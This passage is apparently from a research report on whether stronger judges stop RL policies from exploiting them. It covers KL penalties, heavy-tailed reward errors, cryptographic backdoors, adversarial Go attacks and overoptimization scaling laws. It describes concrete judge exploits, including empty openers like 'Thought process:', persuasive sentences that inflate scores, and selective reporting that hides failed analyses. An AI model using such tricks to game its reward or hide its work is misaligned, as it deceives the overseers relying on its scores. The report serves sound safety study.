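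Z cancels when we compare two outputs, so the odds of an exploit against ordinary work are the starting odds multiplied by exp(reward difference ÷ c). Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in a billion and scores 0.5 above ordinary work. With c = 0.05, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the odds are 0.00002. With c = 0.02, the multiplier is about 72 billion and the odds are 72 to 1. Reducing the penalty by a factor of 2.5 takes the ideal policy from almost never using the exploit to using it about 99% of the time.

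The odds are even when

c = reward difference ÷ ln(1 ÷ starting probability)

which is about 0.024 here. For an exploit a billion times rarer still, this value is about 0.012. At the end point, then, being a billion times rarer protects the judge only as much as doubling the penalty would.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used the gradients of a reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to search for text that it would score highly. The best text scored 2.57 points above the average output of the policy, Llama 2-chat, which had about a one in 10⁵⁸² chance of writing it. Even so, by the formula, the ideal policy would prefer this text to an average output once c fell below about 0.0019.

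No one will ever sample an output that rare. The judge and the policy were also about the same size, so a much stronger judge wasn't needed to keep the policy from finding this exploit. But the search did not select for likely text, so the result does not rule out exploits that the policy would write far more often.

### Why the end point says nothing about the route

The formula describes the best policy, but training might not reach it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to approximate the chosen target in training. With c = 0.02, the best policy uses the one-in-a-billion exploit almost every time, but a run as short as Wang's would almost certainly never sample the exploit unless its probability rose first.

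Training can also miss the ideal policy when the model can't represent it exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this case for a judge that only accepts or rejects. The paper predicts that with a small penalty, training will collapse onto a few accepted outputs, because repeating one accepted output is much easier to learn than the ideal mix of all of them. This prediction is qualitative, but it suggests that early luck matters. A run that settles on correct solutions might never find the exploits, while a run that samples an exploit early might use it far more than the formula predicts.

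*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the total share of bad outputs with an equation, assuming the checker makes random errors. Without a penalty, this share goes to zero or to 100%, depending on which side of a threshold the checker falls. With a penalty of any size, the share settles between these extremes, though a very small penalty may leave almost every output bad.

A penalty can't remove an exploit altogether either, only make it rare. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the ideal policy gives some probability to every output the starting policy could produce.

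### When the judge's errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from a flawed judge by keeping the policy near its starting point. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

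Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1 ÷ t³. A policy can behave normally except that one in 100,000 of its outputs has an error above a million. Its average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Rarer and larger errors give the same gain with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. The proxy reward can therefore grow without bound while true quality is no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, which is large enough for a KL penalty to discourage.

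The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have heavy tails. For example, Starling's scores for 16,000 outputs from Llama-7B-chat were roughly bell-shaped. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no ceiling.

But independence probably fails in practice, and they suspect this is why experiments still find overoptimization. In their example, the judge is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs but makes random errors, averaging zero, on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre outputs that the judge happens to overrate, and as selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back toward that of the starting policy.

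*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, keeps the proxy reward from growing without limit for a large family of heavy-tailed rewards. A simpler fix is to bound the score. A judge that returns a number between 0 and 1 can't make arbitrarily large errors, so catastrophic Goodhart is not a danger for the prompted judges in most of the experiments described so far. Ordinary exploits are still possible with a bounded score, since the one-in-a-billion example needed an advantage of only 0.5.

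### Exploits that exist but that no feasible search would find

Claim B depends on the difference between an exploit that exists and one that training finds. Cryptography relies on a similar distinction. The key to an encrypted message exists, and anyone could find it by trying every possible key, but that would take too long.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that a classifier can have this kind of protection. Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can forge one.

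Garg and colleagues begin with a classifier that small changes to its input can fool. The source of the data attaches a short signature to each input. A new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid and otherwise uses the old classifier's label. An attacker who alters an input now has to forge a signature for the altered version. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every short signature until one works, so inputs that fool the new classifier still exist, but an efficient attacker cannot find them.

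The classifier also needs the public key, so each input carries its own. An attacker might replace that key with one whose private key they know. To prevent this, the construction encodes the public key with an error-correcting code, so replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed.

Garg and colleagues also built a version in which the classifier must always choose one of two labels. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, while attackers with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time. They also proved a converse, that any such gap between efficient and unlimited attackers implies that certain problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

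Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used similar tools to opposite effect. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details. Without the key, an efficient tester who can only query the model cannot find any input on which its output differs from a clean model's. Seeing some of the altered applications doesn't help the tester make new ones, and further training does not necessarily remove the backdoor. For certain simple types of model, even someone who has all the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor.

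This work supports both sides. It proves that a model can have a fooling input close to every ordinary input, even though no efficient search can find one without the key. That is an extreme version of what Claim B requires. It also shows that testing can't certify a judge as free of exploits, because a perfectly robust model and a backdoored one can be impossible to tell apart.

No trained judge is known to have protection of this kind. A proof would have to show that anyone who could efficiently find an exploit could also solve a problem researchers believe is hard, and no such proof exists for a judge trained in the ordinary way. The signature construction doesn't transfer easily, because something would have to sign only the policy's good outputs, and a system that could do this would already be the judge developers want. Garg and colleagues left open whether practical tasks such as image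 classification can have this protection.

In the backdoored models, the protection comes from a secret that someone planted on purpose, and ordinary training doesn't plant one. Even some deliberate backdoors may lack such a secret. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are not cryptographic.

Existing results suggest that flaws in neural networks are often easy to find. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the inevitability theorems to a new family of untrained networks, and describes an earlier proof that small gradient steps find the fooling inputs in a related family. Exploits of trained judges are also easy to reuse. The largest judge that Lyu and colleagues trained against accepted "{" on most problems, so a policy that happens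 to output it once has an exploit that works on most of its prompts. The cryptographic backdoors are designed to prevent such reuse.

Claim B needs less than a cryptographic guarantee, though. Such a guarantee holds against every efficient algorithm, and its strongest form holds even against algorithms that read the judge's weights. A policy in reinforcement learning searches much less effectively, because it learns only from the scores of outputs it has sampled. Kwa and colleagues needed about eight hours of gradient search to find their high-scoring text, and the policy would not have written it in any number of training runs. A judge could therefore be effectively unexploitable in training and still be easy for a dedicated attacker to fool.

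## The argument that a stronger judge puts exploits out of reach

Claim B relies on the policy being a far weaker searcher than a dedicated attacker. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Training can reinforce only outputs that the policy produces.
2. Fooling a stronger judge takes skill that a weaker policy lacks.
3. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, and makes them on outputs further from what the policy normally writes.
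4. Training is finite.

If all four are true, the outputs that would fool the judge are too rare or too difficult for the policy to produce before the run ends. In terms of exposure, the judge's strength keeps the false-positive rate low, and the policy's weakness keeps p low.

Training is finite, and an update needs an output to work on, but these facts give less protection than they seem to. A thousand steps at the batch size Huang and colleagues used would produce more than 8 million responses, and p can rise as the policy changes. The argument therefore depends mostly on its premises about skill and about mistakes, both of which contain the word "stronger".

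### Five measures of strength

A judge can be stronger than a policy in at least five ways. It may have more parameters. It may be better at solving the task, or better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is what AUC measures. It may spend more compute on each verdict, by reasoning first or taking a vote over several attempts. Or it may be better at resisting inputs that a person or training process has selected for misleading it. Claim B depends on this resistance. Developers can look up a judge's size and test scores, but they have to attack it to measure this resistance.

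In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues show how much these measures can differ. The paper is also the source of the "Thought process:" pattern in the exposure experiments. The researchers gave judges ten answers with no content, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Let's solve this problem step by step." Each judge also saw the question and the correct answer and had to decide whether the submitted answer matched, so every acceptance was a mistake.

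| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted | Empty answers accepted after reasoning and a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 0.88 | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 0.80 | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.90 | 0.1% | not tested |

VerifyBench is a public test for judges that have a reference answer. The agreement figure is Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 72-billion-parameter judge beats its 7-billion-parameter sibling on size, accuracy and agreement with people, but it accepts empty answers about five times as often. (Even the lead in accuracy is not uniform. On a harder version of VerifyBench, the smaller judge is ahead by 80% to 78%.)

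Master-RM-7B is the same size as the smaller Qwen judge. Zhao and colleagues made it by fine-tuning that judge on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong, none of which overlapped with the ten test answers. A judge fine-tuned on the graded answers alone accepted only 1.1% of the empty answers, so most of the improvement came from training on graded answers. Such training does not always help, since Huang and colleagues' verifier was accurate but still exploitable.

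Resisting exploits is not enough either, because a judge that rejected every answer would be perfectly robust but give the policy nothing to learn from. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, accepted fewer empty answers than any other model in its family, but its verdicts on real answers agreed with people's barely more than chance would (0.10).

Between these extremes, the false-positive rate rises sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, is low at 7 and 14 billion, and climbs again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues tentatively suggest that the last rise occurs because a large model may solve the problem itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's. If so, the judge makes this mistake because it is good at the task.

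To test this, they removed the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. The large judge's acceptance of empty answers fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, and from 79% to 3% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

### A policy that needed no skill

Zhao and colleagues found the weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the 72-billion-parameter model in the table, which was given the correct answers. The policy made one pass through at most 30,000 questions, with four attempts at each. During the run, its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. When it was then tested on 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:"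 and the rest were similar openers. The judge accepted about 90% of all these responses.

This is a single run, but it is some evidence against Claim B. The judge had ten times as many parameters as the policy, and no one had planted the exploit. The exploit was also close to the policy's normal writing, since a good solution can begin with "Thought process:" and the policy only had to stop there. Lyu and colleagues found empty or near-empty patterns in about one in 9,000 responses from their unmodified policy. At that rate, 120,000 attempts would include about 13 of them, even if training did not make them more common. The rate for the policy that collapsed may have been quite different, but it did not need to be high.

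The premise about skill is wrong because the search for exploits combines the policy with an optimizer that scores a very large number of attempts and reinforces what works. A policy that could fool the judge only once in 100,000 attempts would have no talent for it, but it would still succeed about 80 times in 8 million attempts, and every rewarded success would raise the rate. The policy never needs to understand why the judge accepts the output.

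Such exploits also take little ingenuity to find. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million words and short sentences for text similar to the exploits they already had, and tried a few of the closest matches on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

The premise is reasonable for exploits that take skill. To get a false proof past a strong mathematician, for example, the policy has to hide the error where the mathematician would not look, and a weak policy may never manage that. The premise fails for the empty opener "Thought process:", which a weak policy can write as easily as a strong one.

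### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The game of Go provides a cleaner test, because players' strength is easy to compare. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang (not the Wang who ran the judge experiments), Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. It can also search ahead before each move, with a budget measured in "visits" to possible future positions. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

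The attackers trained an adversary program, starting from a random network. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights. A random player loses every game to KataGo and has little to learn from, so the adversary began against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

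The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's own training compute. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which is still about as strong as a top-100 European player. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Against a version of KataGo with a rule that stopped it from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

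The researchers then repeated the training against the patched program. This took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and produced a different exploit. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the group. It won 97% of games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. For most of a losing game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

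Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversaries, and the adversaries beat KataGo. No single scale of strength can describe this cycle, so we can't predict who will win from which player is stronger. Using the exploit also took far less skill than finding it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

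KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then stopped winning against versions that used even modest search. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, it won 47% of games against a defended version at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on its original attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences more thoroughly. They first attacked newer official versions of KataGo, which had trained more than twice as much on ring positions. One new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and it needed 6% as much compute as KataGo. Another used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

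The next defence alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the adversaries it had already faced, but the ninth adversary, which had used 26% as much compute as KataGo, still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The last defence was a strong Go program built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's architecture was to blame. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

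So a player can be far stronger than its opponent on average and still lose to it nearly every time. This refutes the premise about skill as a general rule. It is less clear whether a language-model policy would do as well as the Go adversaries, which could query the victim's network during a game and work up through a series of weaker victims. A policy has neither advantage, but it starts out fluent in the language its judge reads, while the Go adversaries started from random play.

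The Go experiments also partly support Claim B. More search made KataGo harder to beat, although it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The nine-round defence did better against one fresh adversary, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where the adversary stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days. KataGo was close to effectively unexploitable by that adversary at 4,096 visits, but the ninth adversary, which was trained differently, did exploit it.

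### Prompted attackers and trained ones

The best evidence for the premise about skill comes from language models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of models and found that a prompted attacker's success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

Reinforcement learning gives the weaker model two advantages over prompting. The model gets many more attempts, each with a score, and its weights are updated after every batch, so a trick that first worked by luck becomes more frequent. A policy in training only has to produce the trick occasionally and need not be capable enough to devise it, as a prompted attacker must be. The curve for prompted attackers therefore probably overstates how much a capability gap protects a judge during training. Wang's small policies, for instance,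 exploited judges up to 16 times their size.

### What the policy knows and the judge does not

The premise that a stronger judge errs rarely, and far from the policy's normal writing, faces a separate difficulty. Paul Christiano's example of the copied picture, from the first section, was about information and not intelligence. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. A strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. For each output y that A produces, B pays a reward B(y), and the true value of the output is U(y). Paying for outputs works if B(y) is an "efficient estimate" of U(y) relative to A, which means that A cannot predict which way B will be wrong. In that case, for every output y,

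A's expected reward for y = A's expected true value of y

and the output that A expects to earn the most is also the one it expects to be best. If A knows something bad about an output that B cannot see, the equation fails for that output.

Suppose a policy asked to find out whether a drug works runs ten different analyses of useless data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and reports only one that came out positive. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The judge reads a report of a single clean analysis with a positive result. Even a brilliant statistician could not tell from that report that nine others existed, so no amount of extra skill would let the judge catch the problem.

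A selective report reads just like an honest one, so the policy can produce this exploit without departing from its normal writing. If selective reports score higher than frank ones, training makes them more common, whether or not the policy internally represents them as cheating.

Christiano's remedy is to let the overseer see how the agent reached its output. As the LessWrong entry *informed oversight* points out, this requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent thinks. That is easier with language models that write out their reasoning, as long as the written reasoning is what produced the output and the judge gets to read it. In the drug example, a log of every analysis would be enough.

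*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* also suggests that if the judge detects a forbidden act with only a small probability d, it can impose a penalty large enough to make the act unprofitable on average. Jeremy Bentham had earlier held that punishment should grow as it becomes less certain. When an undetected act earns a reward of 1, the penalty has to exceed (1 − d) ÷ d, which is 999 if the judge catches one selective report in 1,000.

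This would not work as intended with GRPO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty. If the judge catches one output in a group of eight and gives the other seven the same score, the caught output has an advantage of −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 999. The scheme needs an update rule that preserves the size of the penalty, and that rule would have to handle rare, very large updates to the policy.

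A judge's low error rate on ordinary outputs also may not last once the outputs change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges that decide whether a model's response is harmful. Attacks on the model produce distorted text unlike anything in the judges' training, and judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on another's. Under these conditions, many judges performed close to random guessing. Smaller models' outputs were also slightly harder to judge than larger models', the opposite of what Claim B would suggest. Reinforcement learning also changes the outputs, shifting them toward whatever the judge scores highly.

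### Does robustness grow with size?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that without specific safety training, larger models are sometimes but not always harder to attack. With adversarial training, in which a model is trained on examples of attacks, larger models needed fewer examples and were often better at resisting a type of attack they had not been trained on.

The same paper finds that the attacker has the advantage at the model sizes it covers. When the defender doubles its spending on adversarial training, the attacker can keep its success rate without doubling its own spending. But this advantage shrinks as models grow. If the trend continued, a large enough model with adversarial training would cost more to attack than to defend. This extrapolation is probably the best empirical case for a long-run version of Claim B, though it concerns judges that developers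 have deliberately hardened.

Size also protects against some attacks much more than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much compute it takes to break the safety training of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The largest model was much better protected than the smallest against GCG, an attack that needs a lot of compute, but barely better protected against JailBroken, which needs little. These attacks target a model's refusals rather than its verdicts, but the pattern matches the contrast between the hidden error in a proof and the empty opener. A larger model increases the compute needed for exploits that already require a lot of it, but may not make the easier ones any harder.

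Persuasive wording is another easy way to exploit a judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 judges score maths solutions that GPT-4o had written with deliberate errors, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then added a sentence of persuasion to the solutions, such as a claim that the judge had consistently supported this kind of reasoning in the past. Every judge gave inflated scores to some of the altered solutions, and larger judges were not much less affected.

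The results for two judges from one family show that the effect of size can be uneven. The appeal to consistency raised scores from Qwen2.5-72B more than those from Qwen2.5-14B on all six sets of problems, by an average of about 4% compared with about 2.4%. When the added sentence appealed to pity instead, the larger judge lowered its scores on all six sets, while the smaller one mostly raised them slightly.

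A 4% inflation in scores is mostly harmless when grading homework, but it can matter more in GRPO. If seven wrong solutions score 3.6 and an eighth wrong solution, with a persuasive sentence, scores 3.7, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 5 and the others zero. In practice, the scores in a group also differ for other reasons, which dilutes the effect, but a small bias that is always in the same direction can add up over thousands of groups.

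The judging prompt can matter as much as the model. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests ten judge models and finds that no family is consistently robust and that robustness depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. How recent the model is may matter too. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of problems, depending on the dataset. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and much smaller model, accepted it on 1.5% in the tests by Lyu and colleagues. The prompts and problems differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something other than size improved.

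### Does robustness grow with reasoning time?

Extra reasoning has a better record than extra parameters of making models harder to attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini became harder to attack in many settings when they reasoned for longer, without the loss of ordinary performance that hardening a model often brings. The paper also lists settings where more reasoning did not help. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but more reasoning made the models easier to attack when the attacker could read it. These results are mildly encouraging for judges if the policy receives only a score, but not if developers also give it the judge's written critique.

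The results for empty answers are much less encouraging (see the last column of the earlier table). Reasoning and a vote of five lowered the large judge's overall false positive rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the small judge's from 13% to 40%. On GSM8K, the small judge's rate rose from 13% to 88%. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the increase. Reasoning may give a judge more opportunity to solve the problem itself, find that its own answer matches the reference, and reply Yes.

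In reinforcement learning, the one direct comparison among these sources favours judges that reason. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies trained with judges of 1.7 billion parameters, only some of which reasoned before scoring. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the gold reward. All the policies eventually earned very high scores from the judges that trained them. The gold reward collapsed with non-reasoning judges, while with reasoning judges it reached a higher peak and then fell, though by less.

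### The version of Claim B that survives

The premise about skill still holds only for exploits with several parts that the policy must get right all at once. Suppose fooling the judge takes four separate moves, and the policy makes each of them by chance in one response out of 100. All four occur together once in 100 million responses, which is too rare for most runs to find. But if each move earns a little extra reward by itself, the policy can learn them one at a time, because each appears about once per 100 responses. The Go adversary needed this kind of sequence of easier wins, so its trainers started it against weak versions of KataGo.

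A stronger judge can remove these intermediate rewards by giving a half-successful trick the same score as an honest failure. A judge that answers only Yes or No also gives no credit for nearly fooling it. But if the reward is the probability the judge assigns to Yes, as in Wang's runs, a trick that raises it from 2% to 5% already scores higher than the rest of its group, even though the judge would still reject the answer.

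Claim B is therefore defensible only with conditions. For a given policy, training method and budget, a frozen judge is effectively unexploitable if three conditions hold. First, the judge rejects the easy tricks that the policy already writes or nearly writes, or at least accepts them less often than the policy's ordinary work. Second, it sees enough of how the policy produced an output that hiding something brings no reward. Third, the remaining exploits take several steps and earn no reward until the last step succeeds.

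A large capability gap helps most against exploits that take several steps, because a more capable judge is more likely to detect a half-finished deception. But the judge can still accept a response like "Thought process:" that contains no answer, and it can't see an analysis that the policy left out. Developers have to address these two problems separately, by attacking the judge before training and by giving it access to the policy's work.

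## What the overoptimization scaling laws say about stronger judges

The conditions above depend on which kinds of exploit a judge has. Other research measures the combined effect of a judge's exploits by finding how far developers can optimize against it before the gold reward starts to fall. Beyond that point, more proxy reward brings less gold reward, which is called overoptimization. Researchers repeat the measurement with judges of many sizes and fit a scaling law, a formula for how the result changes with size. If developers can optimize far enough against larger judges before the decline starts, Claim B could hold in practice even though every judge still has exploits.

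Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI fitted the best-known laws of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

### A reward model in place of human raters

Human ratings would have been too expensive at the scale the study needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. Its scores were the gold reward. It also labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained the judges, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

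The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. The researchers optimized it against each judge, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward. Most of the judges were much smaller than the policy, and the largest had only 2.5 times as many parameters, so the experiment barely tests the case that Claim B is about.

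One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter judge, the answer the judge scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a judge score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a muddled one about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a judge score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for a single prompt vary erratically, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

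### The two formulas

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward, measured from the starting policy's level, follows

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

Each formula has its own coefficient a, which controls how fast the gold reward rises, and b, which controls how strongly the curve bends downward. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted well, not because a theory predicted them. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

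They also suggest what a and b represent. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus random noise, both following bell curves. Picking high scores then partly picks lucky noise, and the share of any increase in score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, half of the apparent improvement is real. This kind of noise slows progress but never reverses it, and Gao and colleagues link it to the coefficient *a*.

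A falling gold reward needs another explanation. If longer answers are better in its training data, a judge might learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Errors like this get worse as optimization moves the policy away from the judge's training data. Gao and colleagues think these errors account for most of b.

### What larger judges and more data change

In reinforcement learning, one value of a fit the results for every judge, so a larger judge helped only by lowering b. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the judge's size, and b again fell as size increased. The trends were roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in size changed a coefficient by about the same amount. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also finds that size helps at a very small scale, where reward models with 160 million parameters consistently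 led to higher gold rewards than those with 70 million.

More training data helped too, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that point, more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, and larger judges generally improved faster. But larger judges did not get past the 2,000-comparison threshold with much less data. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up. Training a judge four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

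The OpenAI experiment also gave weak evidence that two judges with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. If this were generally true, developers could predict robustness from an ordinary test. But the fine-tuned verifier is a counterexample, because it was more accurate than the original and easier to exploit. Accuracy and robustness may have improved together in the OpenAI experiment because all the judges were trained on the same kind of labels in the same way.

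### Where the gold reward peaks

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a ÷ (2b)

The KL divergence there is a² ÷ (4b²), and the gold reward is a² ÷ (4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a ÷ b − 1)

We can convert this to a number of best-of-n samples with the exact relation KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n. We invented the coefficients in this table and set a = 1 throughout.

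| b | KL at the peak | Samples at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.25 nats | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.15 | 11.1 nats | about 180,000 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 25 nats | about 200 billion | 2.5 |

Halving b doubles the highest gold reward. It also raises the number of samples needed to reach that peak, from a number a researcher could easily draw to more than anyone would draw for a single prompt.

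The peak is even more sensitive to b in reinforcement learning, because b appears in an exponent. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.2 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 55. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The same reduction in b would therefore move a peak in gold reward from step 100 to about step 1,200.

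According to these formulas, any positive b makes Claim A true in the limit. The gold reward eventually peaks and then falls, dropping below its starting level at twice the d where it peaked for best-of-n and about 2.7 times that d for reinforcement learning. Claim B is still true in practice if b is small enough that the run ends before the peak.

### How far the formulas can be trusted

The last row of the table is the result of algebra, not a forecast, because its peak is at 25 nats and the best-of-n experiments stopped at about 10.

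Extrapolating to larger judges is just as risky. Suppose b is 0.4 for a judge of 3 million parameters and 0.1 for one of 3 billion, falling by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in size. If that line continued, b would reach zero at 30 billion parameters and then turn negative, which would mean that a large enough judge could withstand unlimited optimization. A curve that levels off just above zero might fit the measured points equally well. Gao and colleagues report no judge with b = 0, so their data don't show which is right. The trend had already failed for smaller judges. Gao and colleagues trained two with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than guessing, and left them out because they did not fit.

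Even b = 0 would not prove that a judge was safe. The judges learned from the gold model's labels, so they may have copied its mistakes. A judge that copied the gold model perfectly would have b = 0 by construction, however many exploits the two shared. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from better imitation of the gold model's flaws. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture differences between the gold reward and what people want.

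The curves also describe a gradual decline, but some exploits appear suddenly. For instance, a smooth curve fitted to the first 400 steps of Su's run with GPT-4o as judge would not have predicted the takeover that followed. Other runs never show the initial rise that the formulas assume. Wang points out that the experiments with prompted judges don't measure overoptimization in this sense, where optimizing the proxy first improves true performance and then worsens it.

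A KL budget is also hard to transfer between methods. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to get the same gold reward, so 10 nats is a lot of optimization for best-of-n and much less for reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early and did not produce a better policy at any given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

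### Does a larger policy overoptimize sooner?

If the capability gap between policy and judge matters, a stronger policy should exploit the same judge sooner. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimizing their usual 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter one against a judge with 12 million parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Its KL also grew more slowly, and was lower than the smaller policy's after the same number of steps.

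"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports similar results with a 3-billion-parameter judge. That comparison is more relevant here because the judge was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. Its size relative to the policy made little difference.

If these results hold generally, overoptimization depends on the judge and hardly at all on the policy. That would help a developer whose policy is catching up with its judge. It would also weaken the argument for Claim B, because training a weak policy against a flawed judge would be no safer than training a strong policy against it.

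The evidence is thin, though, because the study compared only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues call it a brief exploration. They also did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate a judge. They think future models may well be able to, and that the scaling laws may then break down.

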